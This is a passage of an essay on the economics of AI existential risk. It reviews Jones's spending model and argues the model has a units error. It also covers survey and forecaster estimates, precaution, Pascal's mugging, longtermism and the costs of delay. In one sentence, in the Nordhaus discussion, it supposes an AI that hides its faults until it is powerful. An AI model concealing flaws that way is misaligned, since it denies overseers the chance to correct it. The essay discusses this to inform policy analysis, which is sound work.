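The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use roughly this figure, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for their life.

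Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025):

1. To the average American, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000.
2. American GDP per person, the country's yearly output divided by its population, is about $85,000. So avoiding the risk is worth more than a year's income.
3. If the danger would strike once in the next twenty years, people can spread the cost over that time. This comes to $5,000 a year each, or a little over 5% of GDP.

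The 5% is what people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk. If the money would remove only half of it, they should pay at most half as much.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People stayed home, businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If a 0.3% risk of death justified that loss, a 1% risk from AI might justify at least as much. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

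The comparison with Covid is useful mainly because it shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a fairly small chance of death. But people could see Covid killing their neighbours, and they knew that staying at home would reduce infections. With AI, they would have to accept losses to prevent something that has not happened, without knowing how well the precautions work.

### Jones's model

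Jones modeled how much to spend on safety when protection is imperfect. In his model, one typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. The danger strikes once, at the end of a period of several years, and either kills everyone or does not. He chose a starting value for each input, then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from a range.

| Input | Starting value | Range in the simulations |
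|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger strikes (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

If people spend *n* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

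(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ⁿ

No amount of spending can remove the first part of the risk, but the second part shrinks as spending grows. At the starting values, spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, but the risk never falls below 0.5%. Spending is at its best level when another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption.

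Jones reports that, at his starting values, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
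| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 13%.

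He also derives that the best amount to spend is zero if ξ × *T* × *W* is less than 1, where *W* is the value of the lives that money could save, multiplied by the chance of losing them and measured in years of GDP per person. At the starting values, *W* is about 0.6, allowing for people being ten years older when the danger strikes. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

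### A problem with the units

These recommendations look too large by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 a person, and lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, roughly a quarter of what it costs them.

The error seems to come from treating ten years as a single period while measuring the value of a life against one year's consumption. This makes the benefits look ten times too large relative to the costs. The condition for spending nothing has the same error. Spending a year's GDP buys protection worth roughly ξ × *W* years of GDP, however many years the spending takes, so the condition should not include *T*. Without *T*, the starting values give 0.3, so a year's income would buy protection worth less than a third of it, and the best amount to spend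 is zero.

With consistent units, most of the simulated combinations would also give zero. The model would still recommend 15.8% of GDP, but for a starting risk of 10% rather than 1%. These figures come from the March 2025 working paper. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still writes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered, though he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say precisely what the right number was.

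The simpler calculation does not have this problem. A 1% risk of death is still worth $100,000 a person to avoid, if there is a way to avoid it.

### How much risk money can remove

Spending 0.1% of one year's US GDP on protection against AI catastrophe would cost about $29 billion, or $85 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's chance of death by at least 8.5 in a million. If each American has a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe, removing a thousandth of that risk would be more than enough to justify the cost.

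At Jones's starting values, the programme would lower the risk by only about 3.5 in a million. This is because he assumes that spending a full year of American output, about $29 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk, and that the first billion dollars would do only about twice as much good as the last. Someone who thinks the first $29 billion would do three times as much good as he assumes should support the programme. Nobody has measured how much good that first spending would do, and the decision depends on it more than on anything else in the model.

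The first dollars may do more than Jones assumes, because people can start with the cheapest and most promising measures, such as isolating test systems properly or checking orders for made-to-order genes. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to people in other countries. But it is possible that nobody knows how to spend the money well. Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Hubinger, and a larger budget would not by itself produce one. American spending could also fail to protect Americans if someone else built the dangerous system.

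Actual spending is probably tiny by comparison, though good figures are scarce. A pseudonymous blogger, Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts 1% of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. Three OOMs (orders of magnitude) is a factor of 1,000, so the title implies that actual spending is below about $290 million, or less than a dollar per American. This is weak evidence, because the blogger wrote the post with the help of AI and gives Jones's upper figure of 8% of GDP as $1.5 trillion, when it would be about $2.3 trillion.

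Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 0.01% of American GDP. Safety spending at that level is worth its cost if it lowers each American's chance of death by about one in a million. That is much easier to justify than spending 15.8% of GDP, and the argument does not rely on Jones's model.

### Accepting risk in return for growth

Protection takes money, and slowing AI down would also delay the good it could do. In an earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma" (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year.

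How much risk of catastrophe people should accept depends on how much they gain from becoming richer. Suppose every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, so that going from $50,000 to $100,000 is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Decades of fast growth would then be valuable enough to justify a risk of about 33%.

But if each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, all possible doublings together would add no more than twice as much as the first. People who are already comfortable then have little to gain from great wealth, and they lose everything if they die. Economists call such people more risk-averse. At the higher levels of risk aversion that Jones considered, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less.

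The acceptable risk rises again if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra income. If someone with 40 years left could have 80 instead, and valued all those years equally, they would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death. Jones was surprised to find that relatively large risks could be worth taking for this reason.

This result is a good objection to the idea that any risk of extinction is too high, but a much weaker defence of taking the risk now. If careful work could bring the same cures ten years later at half the risk, many people would rather wait, though someone who is already ill might not. A developer who goes ahead now makes that choice for both groups. Also, even someone who would accept a 5% risk for AI's benefits should still pay to cut it to 4% if that is cheap enough.

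### What AI researchers estimate

With consistent units, Jones's model gives very different answers for a 1% risk and a 10% risk. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about the size of this risk in four surveys since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

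When AI Impacts asked about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high figures. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. Another quarter gave 25% or more.

The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, and just 51% gave 10% or more in 2024, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. A small shift was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

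Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking people about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. The objection has some merit, since few people would think of a percentage unless asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it randomly assigns different versions of the question to check whether the wording matters. In 2023, the median answer to each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that small changes in wording make little difference, but it can't show what people would have answered if nobody had mentioned extinction.

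Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. AI Impacts avoided most of this bias by writing to everyone who had published at the chosen venues, though nine in ten did not reply.

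Its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at those venues. Some people from those companies are more worried than the median researcher. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews cannot show what most employees think.

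People who worry about extinction do not necessarily support a particular policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but equal shares wanted AI to develop faster and more slowly over the next five years (34% each). More were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%).

### What forecasters estimate

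AI researchers know how AI works, but few have practice predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares experts with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions. Most of these superforecasters qualified through tournaments on world politics, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years.

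*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022, about half of them superforecasters. Over four months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question was about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute now puts the same question to a standing panel, which it started in June 2025 and had expanded to 339 experts by that November. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026, when the institute asked experts to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

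| Group | Median chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% |

In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how capable AI will become. In their written reasons, forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a catastrophe of this size.

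Superforecasters gave a median chance of 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts. They seem to doubt that serious accidents would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths more than they doubt that the accidents will happen.

To find out why people disagree, the institute also recruited 22 people for a joint study, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much after working through the arguments together. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

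Jones's calculation uses a risk of death, which these forecasts don't give directly. A 10% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity gives the average person at least a 1% chance of dying in it. Jones also starts from 1%, but over ten years instead of about 75. The AI Impacts figure is harder to convert, because the question had no deadline and people can lose power without dying. Forecasters may also have assumed that governments and companies will take precautions, in which case the risk without precautions is higher.

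### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. (Arvind Narayanan is not the podcaster Prakash Narayanan, who put the chance of doom at zero.) They consider three ways to estimate a probability:

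1. People can count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car crashes. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened.
2. They can calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid with a known orbit. No such theory exists for AI.
3. They can use their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that on this subject such estimates are little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

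They do not think a good forecasting record solves the problem. Such a record comes mostly from questions about fairly ordinary events and reveals little about whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If someone correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happened and the forecaster looked too pessimistic. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked even in this way.

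Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

The spread of opinion supports them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known people ranging from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers. Three mathematics professors put the risk of humanity's downfall by 2050 at 60% to 80%, while others thought too little was known to give a figure. Even Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business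 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The usual reply is that a government's decisions imply an estimate of the risk even if it refuses to give one. Take the $85-a-person programme again, and suppose officials believe it would remove a tenth of the risk. It is then worth its cost if the risk is above $85 ÷ (0.1 × $10 million), or 0.0085%. Officials who reject it on grounds of cost are acting as if the risk is lower than that. The sceptics in the joint study gave an estimate 14 times as high.

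This reply is right that doing nothing is also a bet. But it shows only what officials would have to believe if they weighed costs and benefits consistently, and does not make anyone's estimate more accurate. Officials could also reject the programme because they expect it to achieve less. If it would remove only a thousandth of the risk, it is worth its cost only when the risk is above 0.85%, which is well above the sceptics' figure.

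Working out such a threshold is a better use of uncertain estimates than arguing over whether the true figure is 2% or 10%, because people who disagree about the exact number can sometimes agree on whether the risk is above the threshold. One reader of Hanania's essay thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response. That is true for a programme costing $85 a person if it would remove at least a thousandth of the risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP for a decade would be very wasteful at 1% and could be a bargain at 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against very expensive measures than against cheap ones.

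## Precaution and very small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not rely on probabilities nobody can check. But others argue that if a disaster would be bad enough, not knowing how likely it is gives people a reason to guard against it. Several arguments of this kind give extreme outcomes more weight than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. Critics usually object that the same reasoning would justify almost anything.

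### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection against a grave harm. The weak version goes little further. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective, so the weak version rules out one bad reason for waiting but still allows good ones. Ng could accept it, since his main complaint was that he did not know what work would help.

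Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence comes close, because its signatories wanted a ban until scientists broadly agreed that the technology could be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that nobody can consistently follow a strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action not proven harmless, because inaction carries risks too. A government that bans advanced AI because it might kill people may also be blocking medicines that would have saved some. It cannot prove that the ban is harmless, so under the principle it may neither allow the technology nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers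 of a new technology more readily than the dangers of going without it.

He proposes a narrower rule, though, for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this rule, people should compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. They should also consider what the precaution costs and whether it might cause a disaster of its own.

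If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of waiting is ten years of slower growth and later cures, maximin favours waiting. It doesn't favour either option if waiting could also end in extinction, for example because a less careful country builds the system first. Maximin also works badly in everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who always followed it would take a tedious job in New York over a good one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Sunstein avoids this problem by using maximin only when nobody can estimate the odds, which excludes flying because the odds of a crash can be estimated.

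Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters about whether AI is such a case. If no estimate can be trusted, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI meets Sunstein's condition, and their argument may support more caution than they intended. If the forecasts are good enough to use, governments can weigh costs and benefits as usual and don't need a special rule.

### When the worst case dominates the sum

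The worst cases matter more in an ordinary calculation when disasters become rarer only slowly as they get bigger. Adult heights have a thin tail, so a man of 2.2 metres is very rare and nobody is 4 metres tall. Deaths in wars have a fat tail, so a war far deadlier than average is unusual but plausible.

If a disaster that kills ten times as many people is only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds twice as much to expected deaths as the one before it, and the largest size adds more than all the others put together. If it were 20 times as rare, each increase would add half as much as the one before, and the largest disasters would add little to expected deaths. Very few disasters of the largest sizes have happened, so past data are a poor guide to which pattern holds.

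Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, took this much further in a 2009 paper on climate change:

1. People have limited data on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They are unsure how much warming to expect, and also how wide the range of possibilities is. The second doubt gives the distribution a fat tail.
2. A loss hurts more when people are already poor. In the formulas economists commonly use, the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
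3. In the far tail, the harm can therefore grow faster than the probability shrinks. The expected loss is then infinite, and people should be willing to give up almost anything now to have a little more in the worst future.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem, but he did not conclude that the world should spend all its money on the climate. In practice economists have to cap the loss somewhere, and he argued that the answer may depend more on that cap, which is close to a guess, than on the inputs they usually argue about.

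William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Anyone who accepts the second step has to pay an unlimited sum to remove any chance of ruin, however small, such as the chance of being hit by an asteroid that will almost certainly miss. People don't behave as though they believed this. Nordhaus also argued that if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, people can learn this and cut emissions faster before the worst happens.

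His first point also applies to AI. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would cost $80 quadrillion. Because that sum is finite, the value of removing the risk depends on its probability. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $80 million, and removing a 1% chance would be worth $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. His second point is weaker here, because an AI that hid its faults until it was powerful would give people little chance to change course. Weitzman's more modest claim, that the result depends on a worst case for which there are almost no data, applies to AI at least as well as to the climate.

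### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky invented a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which shows how badly expected-value reasoning can go wrong when the stakes have no limit. He named it after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a reason to believe in God.

In one version, a stranger demands $50 and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill 10¹⁸ people in another universe. His victim thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he can and will do it. The expected number of deaths is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵, or 1,000, so paying $50 seems worthwhile. If the victim decides the chance is only one in 10²⁰, the stranger can raise his threat to 10²⁵ people, and the expected number of deaths rises to 100,000.

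Almost everyone agrees that the victim should keep the money, but they disagree about why. One suggestion is that a claim to control more lives deserves less belief, so its probability should fall at least as fast as the number of lives rises. Another is to limit how much any outcome can matter. A third is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, although a person could then ignore a large danger by dividing it into enough small ones.

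The published estimates don't support the claim, sometimes made by critics, that people who worry about AI have fallen for the same trick. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10%, and even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's joint study gave 0.12%, about a trillion times the chance the victim gave the stranger. Yudkowsky himself complained in 2009 that people see a large stake and cry "Pascal's wager" without checking whether the probability is small.

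A critic can make a better argument by asking how likely a particular project is to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10% and a project with 100 researchers would remove a thousandth of it. The project then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and each researcher's share of that is one in a million. Even so, one in a million of 8 billion lives is 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. People also act on smaller chances than this without anyone calling it Pascal's mugging. A seat belt, for example, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving a driver's life on a typical trip.

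Accident records show how well seat belts work, but nobody has comparable records for AI safety research, and the thousandth in the example is invented. If the true figure is a ten-millionth, the expected benefit is ten thousand times smaller. If the project makes AI more dangerous by making it more capable, it does harm. The worry about Pascal's mugging is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who defends a weak project by pointing to the size of the stakes, though it gives little reason to dismiss the danger itself.

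### The size of the future

All of these sums leave out people who have not been born. Bostrom counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and Ord made a similar case for a wider audience in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The argument goes like this:

1. Humanity could last for a very long time, so most of the people who will ever live may still be to come.
2. Their lives matter as much as the lives of people today.
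3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
4. So even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else people could do.

Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that about 10¹⁴ future people are at stake if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The estimate rises to 10⁴⁵ if humanity spreads across the Milky Way and conscious digital minds are possible. Greaves and MacAskill compare work for the future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000.

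Even on the lowest estimate, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives in expectation. Saving that many lives with bednets would cost $400 billion, if that were possible at the same price per life. The programme would therefore be more cost-effective than bednets if it cost less than $400 billion.

The higher estimates raise the problem of Pascal's mugging again. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way, without any digital minds, adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people, far more than any likelier possibility adds. They acknowledge that their argument may depend on how people ought to treat very small probabilities.

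In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction deserves to be taken seriously. But he objects to justifying precautions by their effects a million years from now, because nobody knows what would help people who live then. For example, a nuclear war that nearly destroyed humanity might frighten the survivors into being careful permanently. Someone who cared only about the distant future and thought this outcome 51% likely might have to support the war. Schwitzgebel also finds it reasonable to care more about one's children than about descendants a thousand generations away.

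The first of these objections is weaker against preventing extinction than against other attempts to shape the distant future, because extinction would leave no later generations to benefit from anything. The second rejects a moral premise, and no calculation can settle it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces to Bostrom's 2003 essay the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy or medicine. People who reject that essay's premises can still worry about AI, but they have to justify the worry with the same kind of analysis used for those subjects.

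### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count fully but disputes the conclusion. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to expect an enormous future, and so less to gain from protecting it.

Suppose a century of human life is worth *v* and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is

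*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they get this century and the expected future after it, together worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

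Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction adds the same value whether the risk is high or low, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save. Cutting it from 20% to 18% raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.1. Cutting it from 2% to 1.8% also adds a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century.

With 10 billion lives in each century and a constant risk of 20%, the one-in-a-million programme saves 50,000 lives in expectation instead of 100 million, so by the bednet standard it is worth $200 million instead of $400 billion. Many programmes would still meet that standard. Thorstad accepts that some may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

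He also tries assumptions more favorable to the other side. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk adds half a century's worth of value. In the original model, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century adds five-ninths of a century's worth.

The best reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, thinks that humanity is in a dangerous period because its power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the risk will fall if humanity survives this period. Thorstad calculates how many centuries removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

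| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(In his text Thorstad gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16, as in the table.)

So the value can be very large, but only if the danger passes soon and the risk then stays very low. Thorstad doubts both. People attribute today's high risk to new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful still. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety until the risk almost disappeared. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes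 from consumption, whereas dangers such as engineered diseases come from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could probably follow them there.

A superintelligence that shared human goals might itself end the dangerous period by preventing wars, diseases and the creation of hostile rivals. For AI, this is the most important reason to think the period could end, but Thorstad only mentions it in a footnote, where he says it raises too many questions for one paper. If this is right, the danger could pass within a century, though people might not like living under a machine powerful enough to guarantee their safety.

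A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog replied more simply that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%. That possibility alone adds 1% of 160 centuries, or 1.6 centuries, which is 16 times the gain under constant risk. Schwitzgebel conceded that 1% might be a reasonable figure. Thorstad's model therefore limits the value of precaution only for people who are nearly certain that the risk will never fall. But this reply again relies mostly on an unlikely, enormous future, so it will not reassure people who distrust such reasoning.

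### What waiting costs

Jones asked how much risk people should accept for AI's benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long they should delay superintelligence to let that risk fall, considering only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

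Suppose people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit drops to 33.3%.

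This compares launching now with never launching, but launching later may be better than either if safety research is making progress. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. It would be zero if the starting risk were 5%, and 9.4 years if it were 50%.

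Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system is built, when researchers can test it directly. He would therefore move quickly towards that point and be ready to pause briefly before deploying the system widely. He warns that a poorly handled pause could do harm, since it might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work towards less careful developers. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

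The short delays depend heavily on whose interests count. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would keep waiting as long as another year of research improved the chance of surviving AI by more than a year of other dangers reduced the chance of surviving until launch. With the same 20% risk and rate of progress, and an invented 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from everything else, that person would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI was below 1%. But Binder, who built an earlier model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

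In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today" and notes how much it differs from Bostrom's earlier work. In the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

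Bostrom replied that this is not his view all things considered. He said he was exploring one part of a more complicated moral view, and he thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than everyone who might ever exist. A reader who partly agreed with him cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

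The critics are right that the paper cannot show when the world should build superintelligence, since it leaves out most of what people fear losing. Unlike a surgery patient, a developer also makes the choice for everyone else. Bostrom's calculation does show that delay does harm, and that people who want a long delay need to say what they expect it to achieve. But the calculation relies on the unproven assumption that superintelligence would soon lead to a cure for ageing. If the cure took another fifty years, many of the people he counts would die before they benefited.

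### Several catastrophes at once

AI safety also competes with precautions against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that people have to judge large precautions like these together, even if the dangers are unrelated.

If people would permanently give up as much as 20% of their consumption to avert any one of three identical catastrophes, and averting each costs 15%, then each looks worth averting. In Martin and Pindyck's model, though, the benefits of averting catastrophes add up while the costs multiply. At a common level of risk aversion, each catastrophe averted adds 1/(1 − 0.20) − 1, or 0.25, to the benefits and multiplies the costs by 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest ratio of benefits to costs.

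| Catastrophes averted | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.25 | 1.176 | 1.063 |
| Two | 1.50 | 1.384 | 1.084 |
| Three | 1.75 | 1.628 | 1.075 |

People should avert two of the catastrophes and live with the third, even though it is just as bad and costs no more to prevent. Paying to avert the first two leaves them with 72% of their original consumption, so giving up another 15% of what remains hurts more than giving up the first 15% did.

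This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that AI justifies giving up a large share of national income, as Jones did, without asking what it would cost to guard against the other dangers. It hardly affects the case for cheap measures, because if each precaution costs 0.1% of income, paying for one leaves people almost as rich as before, and they can judge the next on its own. Some precautions also protect against several dangers at once. Screening orders for synthetic genes could stop a disease designed with or without AI, so a government that counts only the protection against AI-designed diseases will undervalue screening.

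## Whether ignoring a risk makes it more likely

A risk is endogenous when its probability depends on what people do about it. For example, a government won't pay to screen gene orders if its officials think nobody would order anything dangerous. If they are wrong, their disbelief has made an outbreak more likely.

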